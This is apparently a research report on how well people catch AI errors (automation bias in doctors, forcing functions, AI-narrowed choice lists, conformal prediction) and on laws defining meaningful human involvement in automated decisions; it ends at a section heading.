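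Studies of other medical tasks also report little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of AI for examining lung tissue, in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer that could have harmed the patient in only 0.2% of observations. That figure is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI may have been right, so it is good evidence that the tool was safe to use in the trial but much weaker evidence that the pathologists could catch its mistakes.

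*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with the opposite problem, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. These figures isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion, but radiologists probably wouldn't trust a product for long if it was wrong in 30% of cases.

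### Why doctors miss errors

Limited attention explains part of the problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention among tasks. If most drafts are fine, checking them seems a poor use of attention that other patients need. Biro and colleagues likewise suspect that the many correct drafts in their experiment made the doctors less watchful.

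Skipping the check can even be rational. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can accept the AI's answer or work out their own. This person will accept whenever

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − λ / (γ + β)

Here *P*(AI) and *P*(human) are the chances that each is right, γ is the reward for a correct answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is the cost of the effort. Suppose the reward and penalty add up to $20 and the effort costs $1. Someone who would be right 95% of the time will then accept an answer they expect to be right only 90% of the time. A doctor with a full inbox has a high λ. Much of the harm from a mistake falls on the patient, so the doctor's own β may be too low.

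In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in about 7% of cases, with or without time pressure. However, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. The researchers had too little data for a firm statistical test.

Many people also blame language models' fluency, because a confident and sympathetic draft may seem more reliable than it is. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested it directly.

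O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions are especially hard to catch, as they are in contracts. Biro's experiment gives little support for this. The doctors missed the typing error and the outdated vaccine advice almost as often as the two overlooked emergencies, although 20 doctors are too few to reveal a moderate difference. Omissions are hard for software to catch too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. A hospital that adds a second model to check the first may therefore still miss the question about pregnancy.

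### Judging the case before seeing the draft

One remedy is to have doctors form their own opinion before they see the model's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach with seventy American doctors. For written cases based on real patients, the doctors gave possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and next steps. One group could use a version of GPT-4 from the start. The other answered first, then read the model's analysis and a comparison of the two opinions, and could revise their answers.

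| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary reference tools | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before consulting the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who used the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |

The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who used the AI from the start did significantly better than those who judged first, by 8.9 percentage points. Judging first had no benefit here and may have made doctors do worse. The AI was better than the unaided doctors, so an independent opinion had fewer bad suggestions to guard against. The trial also does not show complementarity, because neither group did better than the AI alone.

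The doctors' answers may have influenced the model as well. Everett and colleagues told it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's opinion, but they saw signs in the transcripts that it did not. A product meant to provide a real second opinion should have the model analyse the case before giving it the doctor's opinion.

Experiments on other tasks give mixed results. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products from an AI summary and customer reviews, and the summary influenced them more when they read it first. This supports having people form their own reading before they see the model's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that committing to an answer first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in simple decisions. But it also cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients'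 risk of violence, and three methods of forcing them to think did not reduce bias.

If doctors had to write a full reply to a patient before seeing the draft, the draft would be pointless. They could instead answer one question in the portal before seeing it, such as whether the patient needs care today. That would take a few seconds and might have helped with the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, but not with the vaccine advice.

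### Questions, planted errors and bonuses

A company can also make people stop and think after the model has produced something. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse.

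Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful. So a hospital that chooses its prompts by asking doctors which they like could choose the wrong one. For the child with stomach pain, a useful prompt might be "What does this reply assume about the cause?" A doctor who sees that question 50 times a day may soon click past it, and an experiment with a few writing tasks can't show how quickly that happens.

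Planted errors are most useful for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often noticed an error without acting on it, revising their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the others.

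A hospital could occasionally plant a wrong draft in the queue and use software to stop it from reaching a patient. The hospital could then measure how often doctors catch errors, which ordinary logs don't show. Measuring one doctor's rate to within about ten percentage points would take about 85 planted errors, or 85 working days at one a day. For a group of 20 doctors, the hospital would have a rough average within a week. Doctors who know about the test may also read more carefully, but *EduPanel* did not test this.

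Pay can change how much people rely on AI, although the best evidence comes from a non-medical task. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images, with an AI's suggestion for each. One group earned a fixed amount for every correct answer. A second earned less per answer but got a bonus for each image they correctly identified themselves. A third could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

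| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

When every image carried a bonus, people often chose to "solve" an image and then gave the AI's answer anyway to earn the extra money. The targeted bonus improved accuracy where people had the most to contribute, but it slowed them down. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15.4 correct images per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. That trade may suit a hospital, which would usually prefer fewer replies with fewer mistakes.

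The targeted bonus depends on the AI being less confident when it might be wrong. If a model confidently attributes a child's ketoacidosis to a stomach virus, the doctor would earn nothing extra for looking more closely. Holstein and colleagues also paid for correct independent answers rather than for catching mistakes. A hospital could pay doctors for each planted error they catch, but it would have to deduct something for false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 drafts were wrong and doctors flagged drafts at the rates in *EduPanel*, they would flag 22 of the wrong drafts and 95 of the good ones.

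## Experiments in which people choose from a list narrowed by AI

Doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone in the diagnosis trial, and this kind of result is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

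The review gives its results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. With a *g* of 0.64, an average person working with AI would score higher than about 74% of the people working alone, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
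| The same, in decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, in creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Only 34 of the 370 results concern creating content, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between decision tasks and creation tasks is significant. In the lamp complaint, picking the remedy is a decision and writing the letter is creation. Companies usually want a person to make the decision and a model to create the content, but in these experiments people and models together did worst at decisions.

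One team of researchers used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, below the 73% the AI scored alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, above the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, so the result usually depended on how well that person judged when to trust the AI.

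The review acknowledges that many of the experiments counted all errors equally, so their averages may not reflect the value of people who prevent rare but very serious mistakes.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 of 451 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Neither help-desk study did so either. Without eight unusual experiments, the second figure shrinks to −0.20.

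AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures for this second review. A model from a different company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no errors in the extracted figures. These checks were small, so the review's exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but its results point in the same direction as those of a review that people did by hand.

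In the newer experiments, combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. The comparison is exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. But it gives some reason to try a design in which the model only rules options out and the person chooses among the rest.

### When a list beats the model's first choice

Suppose an employee has to choose from the list the model offers. *Coverage*, or *c*, is the probability that the right answer is on the list. If the employee picks the right answer with probability *q* when it is there, then

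success = *c* × *q*

If the list includes the right option with probability *c*, and the person picks that option with probability *q* when it is there, the person chooses correctly with probability *cq*. This is better than letting the model act alone only if *cq* is greater than *a*, the probability that the model alone is right. If *a* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.98, *q* must exceed 0.918. In 1,000 complaints, the right remedy is on the list 980 times, and the employee must choose wrongly in fewer than 80 of those. Employees must also do better with the list than without it. If they are right 93% of the time without it, *q* must exceed 0.949.

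These 1,000 complaints include 900 in which the model's first choice is right, 80 in which the right remedy is lower on the list, and 20 in which it is missing. An employee who finds the right remedy in 60% of the 80 corrects 48 of the model's errors. To be right more often than the model, they must reject a correct first choice in fewer than 48 of the 900 cases (5.3%). Even a perfect employee could correct only 80 of the model's 100 errors, so the detection rate *d* in the formula for checking drafts cannot exceed 80%.

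The length of the list changes both *c* and *q*. With one item, *c* equals *a* and the employee has nothing to choose, so the result is the same as full automation. With every possible option on the list, *c* is 1 and *q* is whatever the employee achieves alone. Between these extremes, each added item can raise *c* but gives the employee another way to choose wrongly. Complementarity requires an intermediate length that produces better results than both extremes.

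### Keeping the options within a margin of the best

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, looked for such a length in tasks where each decision changes the situation for the next. Their software first has an AI score every possible action. It then rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

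scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

An action stays on the list if its scaled score is within a margin ε of the best. If four actions score 70, 66, 50 and 20, their scaled scores are 1.00, 0.92, 0.60 and 0.00.

| Margin | Lowest scaled score allowed | Actions on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 4 |

With the same margin of 0.1, the list would shrink to one action if the second had scored 0.85, and grow to three if the third had scored 0.91. The person therefore has more actions to choose from when the AI gives the top actions similar scores.

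The full rule also adds a small random amount to every score except the best, so an action just outside the margin sometimes gets onto the list. This makes people's average results change gradually as the margin changes, which makes the margin easier to tune.

A weakness of the rescaling is that adding an absurd action can raise the scaled scores of the others. If a fifth action has a score of −480, the other four have scaled scores of 1.00, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.91, so they all fall within a margin of 0.1, although nothing about them has changed. A shop that included "ignore the customer" among the possible remedies could lengthen every list this way.

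The AI's scores alone cannot show which margin is best, because that depends on how well people choose. The researchers therefore treat the margin as a setting to test on people:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and let people do the task with the margin at the middle of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. Drop a half if its results are so far below the best that it is unlikely to contain the best margin.
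3. Divide each remaining part in two and repeat, with more trials for each margin.

Neighbouring margins give similar results, so a trial at 0.25 also provides information about 0.24, and the search needs fewer trials than testing every margin equally would.

The margin ranges from 0, where the AI acts alone, to 1, where the person chooses freely. In principle, the best margin does at least as well on average as either extreme. This guarantee depends on having enough trials to find that margin and on later cases resembling the trials. If the best margin turns out to be 0, the company doesn't need the person for this task.

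### The wildfire game

To test the method, Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online, who between them played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and fire may spread from the other burning tiles to their neighbours, more easily where there are more trees. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire dies out.

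The AI was a small network, not a language model, and had learned the game from 150,000 practice rounds. The software greyed out every burning tile outside the margin, and the player could not select them. The researchers tried about 40 margins, with 400 rounds for each.

People did best with a margin of about 0.1. Their results were 29.65% better than those of people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% better than the AI's. The measure is roughly the number of tiles that caught fire, with later ones counting slightly less. If people choosing freely lost 70 tiles, the AI would lose about 50.4, and people choosing from its list about 49.2.

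This is complementarity in a task where the AI was much better than the people. In the earlier experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Here the software had already removed the choices it rated as clearly worse, so the players didn't have to judge when to trust it. They had no information that the AI lacked, since both saw the same forest. They apparently chose better than the AI did among options it rated almost equally.

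But letting the AI play by itself would have achieved about 94% of the improvement over people alone. For a real forest, one more tile in a hundred may well be worth a person's time. A company that pays someone to choose a remedy for every complaint would have to decide whether the remaining 6% of the improvement justifies the expense.

The 2.31% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best margins after seeing the results, and the best of 40 is usually partly due to luck. Several margins beat both the people and the AI, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The researchers note that this is one toy game and that they used the same margin on every turn, although varying it by situation might work better.

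### Choosing inside or outside the list

The wildfire players could not choose an option outside the list. Designers of office software would usually add a box for writing something else, and an earlier experiment tested whether letting people choose outside the list helps. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, had 2,751 people sort 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and bicycle. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and an image-recognition program was right 84.8%.

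The program produced a *prediction set*, a list of the categories that could plausibly be right. The usual way to build one is *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases with known answers to set a minimum score for the list. A shop that wants the right remedy on the list at least 95% of the time could take 99 old complaints and note the score the model gave the right remedy in each. It would sort these scores from highest to lowest and use the 95th, say 0.12, as the minimum. For each new complaint, it would list every remedy that scores at least 0.12. This meets the 95% target on average if new complaints resemble the old ones.

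The experiment tested every list that this method could produce for each photograph and collected 194,407 answers. When the list included the right category, people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on very easy photographs. The researchers used this pattern to speed up the search for the best setting. They assume that someone who picks the right answer from a list of five would also have picked it from a list of three that contained it, so one answer counts as evidence about several list lengths.

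Some people had to choose from the list, while others could also select "Other" and name any category. Those limited to the list did better at every setting a designer would consider. This is surprising at first, because they were certain to be wrong whenever the list lacked the right answer.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing two counts among the people who could choose an answer outside the list. Cases in which the list lacked the right answer and the person found it anyway were less common than cases in which the list contained it and the person got it wrong. This explains the result only in part, because the second count includes people who picked a wrong item from the list, which a strict list would not have prevented.

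A small extension of the formula isolates the effect of leaving. With a way out,

success = *c* × *q*′ + (1 − *c*) × *r*

Here *r* is the probability that the person finds the right answer when the list lacks it, and *q*′ is the new probability of picking it when the list has it. *q*′ is probably lower than *q*, because people sometimes write their own answer even when the list has the right one. If *c* = 0.98 and *r* = 0.5, the box for writing something else adds one percentage point of success, and a fall of just over one point in *q* cancels it. If *c* is only 0.80, the box adds ten points, and it would take a fall of 12.5 points in *q* to cancel them. The box therefore helps most when the list often lacks the right answer.

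The average also doesn't show who is harmed by the list. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count the cases in which a person would have been right alone but fails because the right answer is not on the list. If the list omits the right remedy for 20 of 1,000 customers' complaints, and an unaided employee would have handled 12 of those correctly, the list harms 1.2% of customers, though it may help many more.

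In their tests with the same kind of photographs and five image-recognition programs, every setting that narrowed the list caused some harm of this kind. The settings with the highest accuracy harmed more than 1% of cases, so a company that wants to stay below a limit like that may have to accept longer lists and more errors overall.

A shop could estimate this measure before showing anyone a list. It would run the model on old complaints that employees had resolved correctly without it, then count how often the model's list left out the remedy the employee chose. The estimate assumes that a person who finds the right answer among all the options would also find it on a shorter list that contains it. Straitouri and colleagues point out that no experiment can check this directly, since nobody can make the same decision twice under the same conditions. Their measure also counts every error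 as equally bad.

### Short lists when the model is sure

A prediction set can be short when the model's confidence is high and longer when it is low, whereas Gmail's Smart Reply always showed three answers. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether varying the length helps people choose. They randomly gave 450 people no list, a fixed list of three, or a list of varying length that contained the right answer about as often as the fixed list did. Everyone could choose outside the list and saw the correct answer after each question.

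People were more accurate with varying lists than with fixed ones in all three tasks, and more accurate than people without a list. The fixed list did not significantly help people identify objects in photographs. Lists did not consistently make people faster, perhaps because reading a list takes time.

The table applies the formula to the varying lists. The last column shows how often people would have to pick the right answer, when it was on the list, to be right as often as the model's first choice.

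| Task | Model's first choice right | Coverage | Average length | Required *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 88.5% |
| Emotions in online comments | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 73.2% |
| Kinds of name in a sentence | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 92.8% |

For emotions, people with a varying list were right 59.1% of the time. Even if all their correct answers came from the list, they picked the right answer when it was listed only about 64% of the time, short of the 73% they needed to match the model alone. The model alone also did better with names. People with lists beat it only with photographs, where people without lists beat it too. In both text tasks, a company interested only in accuracy would have done better to use the model's first choice, without paying people to choose.

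The researchers had told people how often the list would contain the right answer, and people chose from the varying lists about that often. In the emotion task, for example, the lists contained the right answer 92% of the time, and people took 92% of their answers from them. Matching the rate in this way may be a mistake. A person who cannot tell which lists lack the right answer, and answers from outside the list 8% of the time at random, will mostly do so when the list contains the right answer, and would do better always to choose from the list. This may partly explain why strict lists did better in the experiment with "Other".

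Coverage is an average, and it can be much lower for some kinds of case. In the photograph task, the model was poor at recognising some objects, including bandages, batteries and buckets, and people tended to identify these less accurately with its lists than without them. A shop's list could miss the right remedy in 9 of 900 routine complaints and 11 of 100 unusual ones. Overall coverage would be 98%, but coverage of unusual complaints would be only 89%, so an employee handling one should trust the list less.

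### Complaints and clauses

A photograph of a bear has one right label, which the researchers know, while a complaint about a cracked lamp may have two or three acceptable remedies. This makes the employee's task easier in one way. If coverage means the chance that the list includes at least one acceptable remedy, both *c* and *q* will be higher than when only one answer counts. But acceptable remedies can differ greatly in cost, so the employee needs to do more than find one. The wildfire method suits this better because it tunes the list on a graded result. Instead of burnt tiles, a shop could use the cost of the remedy plus the cost of any repeat complaint.

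However, tuning on people's results takes many cases. To reliably detect the difference between a margin that leads to 90% good outcomes and one that leads to 91%, a shop would need about 13,500 complaints for each margin. Unlike Taobao, most shops could not collect that many quickly. Tuning is even harder for contracts, because a company may wait years to learn whether it chose the right liability clause.

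A language model's scores are also weaker than the wildfire AI's, which estimated how many tiles would burn, the outcome the players cared about. A language model's probabilities partly reflect how typical a piece of text is, so a common remedy may outscore a better one. Even with poor scores, conformal prediction can reach the promised coverage by lowering the score threshold, which makes the lists longer. But it can only list options that someone has given the model to score. If the model writes its own proposals and they don't include a replacement lamp, lowering the threshold won't add one. A shop should therefore have the model score a fixed set of remedies.

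The promise also no longer holds when the cases change. If the shop shortens its refund period from 14 days to 7, the old complaints no longer show which remedies are right, and the shop needs new complaints with checked answers. Similarly, a company that revises its playbook needs new clauses with checked answers.

Narrowing probably helps most when there are many options. The photographs had 16 possible labels, and a hospital network may have thousands of doctors to recommend. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study in which doctors and nurses using a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions improved their diagnosis in one of every eight to ten cases. A shop with five remedies would gain much less, and a lawyer choosing between a preferred clause and one fallback would gain almost nothing. If the software dropped the fallback because it scored badly, a lawyer who knew that the supplier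 was nearly bankrupt would lose the better option and save only a few seconds of reading.

The strict list may work less well for people who know something the program does not. The people sorting photographs had no information about the picture beyond what the program had seen, so they had little chance of being right when the list was wrong. An employee who has heard about a batch of cracked lamps, or a lawyer who has spoken to the client, could have a much higher *r*. Although they would sometimes abandon a good list, a box for writing something else would probably help them overall, especially in unusual cases where coverage is low.

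When a strict list has one item, the employee can only click on it, so the outcome is the same as if the software had acted alone, and the click takes time. A shop that insists on strict lists could process those cases automatically and leave its employees the complaints with more than one option. If it also wants a person to be able to stop a wrong refund in the remaining cases, it has to let employees reject the whole list.

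## Laws on what counts as a human decision

Several laws restrict decisions that software makes about people without a person taking part. Under these laws, having an employee approve the model's output can change which rules a company has to follow, even if the employee never catches an error. (Liability for a chatbot's wrong statements is different, because Air Canada would have owed Jake Moffatt the same money if an employee had approved the chatbot's answer.) Regulators have therefore had to say when approving an output counts as making a decision. Their usual test is *meaningful human involvement*, which means a person counts as deciding only if they have the authority, information and time to decide otherwise.

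### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The oldest rule of this kind that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, mentions is a French law from 1978, the year Sheridan and Verplank published their scale. It barred courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing. The EU's current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers a case that meets three conditions:

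1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing". This includes *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's reliability, health, work or similar qualities.
3. The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them "similarly significantly". The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human intervention.

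A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company avoid Article 22 by paying someone to press a button. According to Rijo, they held that Article 22 still applies when a reviewer approves every score.

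### A credit score that counted as the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to lenders. A woman called OQ in the court papers could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

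A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether that was right. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, considers each of the three conditions. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the third condition, the judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that a score with such a determining role was itself an automated decision, even though a bank formally made the final one.

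The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank usually could not explain that logic because it did not know it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

The judgment may not extend to products that people use differently. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores. The judges did not say what percentage would count as "almost all" or examine what bank employees did before refusing a loan. A lender that often approved people with low scores might have a good argument that its staff made the decisions.

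### Staff who nearly always click the first option

Suppose an insurer's model lists three options for each claim, and employees click the first one 98% of the time. A customer could use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the ranking was the decision. The comparison is imperfect because the insurer both runs the model and employs the staff, so the customer knows whom to ask for an explanation. A court could reach the same result more simply by finding that the employees were not meaningfully involved.

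However, 98% agreement could also mean that the model is nearly always right. The figure does limit how many errors the staff can be catching, since they must change an option to correct it:

share of errors caught ≤ share of first options changed / share of first options that are wrong

If 10% of the model's first options are wrong and staff change 2% of all first options, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, staff could be catching every error. To defend its process, the insurer needs to know how often the model is wrong as well as how often staff agree with it.

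The insurer should also look at refusals separately. Suppose the model recommends paying 900 claims and refusing 100, and staff overrule 60 of the payments but only one of the refusals. They follow the model in 93.9% of all cases but 99% of the recommended refusals. Customers whose claims were refused, who have the most to lose, would then have the strongest case that no person made the decision.

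The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found a similar pattern in recruitment. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers it contacted believed their software only supported decisions. In one case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. Managers have been trained to review every score, but they concentrate on the green candidates and just glance at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, so the same manager can make human decisions about some candidates and automated decisions about others.

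A log that records only clicks would not distinguish the two. It would also have to record whether the manager opened the candidate's answers, and even that would not prove that the manager read them.

In 2019 the ICO warned that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, and advised that companies' monitoring should flag reviewers who always agree and cannot show that they assessed the case. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), reviewers should also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. When a company pays staff per case, as Alibaba did, they earn slightly less if they stop to think.

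### The British and Californian definitions

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

The Act also loosened the rules for companies that fail the test. A significant automated decision is now generally lawful in the UK, provided that the company tells people about it and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The main remaining restrictions concern sensitive data. In the EU, such a decision is still unlawful unless an exception applies.

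The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from March 2026, describes what a reviewer should do and have:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

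The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Designing the system does not count as involvement in its later decisions. Under this draft, decisions in Meincke and Terwiesch's sixth workflow, in which managers read some chats afterwards, would be solely automated. A supervised agent's decision would also be solely automated if it took effect before the employee had considered it. The ICO's consultation closed in May, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November.

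Parliament set a much less demanding standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An approve button would seem to provide that opportunity even if the employee pressed it without reading the proposal.

California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. For human involvement, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The rules apply only to decisions that provide or deny services in finance and lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, according to Willkie's *CPPA Approves Regulations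 on Automated Decisionmaking Technologies* (2025). A business that uses the technology for such a decision must notify people beforehand.

The British and Californian definitions overlap a good deal, and neither sets a minimum time per case. An employee with training and authority might satisfy them on paper after spending forty seconds on a case. The Dutch regulator's 2025 guidance adds a more useful requirement that reviewers consider relevant factors the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. For example, an employee might remember that morning's reports of cracked lamps and take them into account.

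### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a person really makes the decision. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies to certain high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Companies that build these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

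Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it recommends decisions for people to make. That description fits both systems that offer a single draft and systems that offer several options. But people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it, and a builder might try to comply with little more than a warning in the manual. Another article requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

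These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet.

### A refund, an insurance claim and a closed account

The table shows which laws would probably apply if software alone refused a €20 refund, refused a health insurance claim or closed an account. Account closure has two rows because the laws that apply depend on the type of account.

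| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | UK rules | California's rules | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop refuses a €20 refund | Usually not | Usually not | No | No |
| An insurer refuses a health claim | Yes | Yes | Insurance is not listed | Probably not |
| A bank closes an account over suspected fraud | Yes | Yes | Listed, but exemptions for financial data may apply | No |
| A ride-hailing company closes a driver's account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 |

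If an employee reviewed each case properly, these decisions would no longer count as automated under the first three laws. The last column would stay the same.

The refund usually falls outside the rules because €20 matters little to most people. It also falls outside them if the software only applies a limit that a person has set, such as 14 days for reporting damage, because the ICO's draft does not count applying a simple human rule as a decision by the system. A model that assesses whether the customer is honest is different because it evaluates a person. The draft also warns that the same decision may affect some people much more than others. A company that cannot tell who would be more affected should give everyone the safeguards.

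Refusing the health claim clearly affects the customer. An EU insurer might argue that its contract makes automation necessary, but because the claim involves health data, the insurer would also need the customer's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. The AI Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, which does not obviously include deciding claims. California's list includes denying healthcare, and a customer there might argue that refusing to pay for treatment does that.

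California's list includes bank accounts, since financial services cover "the provision of deposit or checking accounts", according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*. The AI Act covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022.

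The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber disagrees, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling. The EDPB says Uber has stopped the violations.

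### The objection that a human check excuses a faulty system

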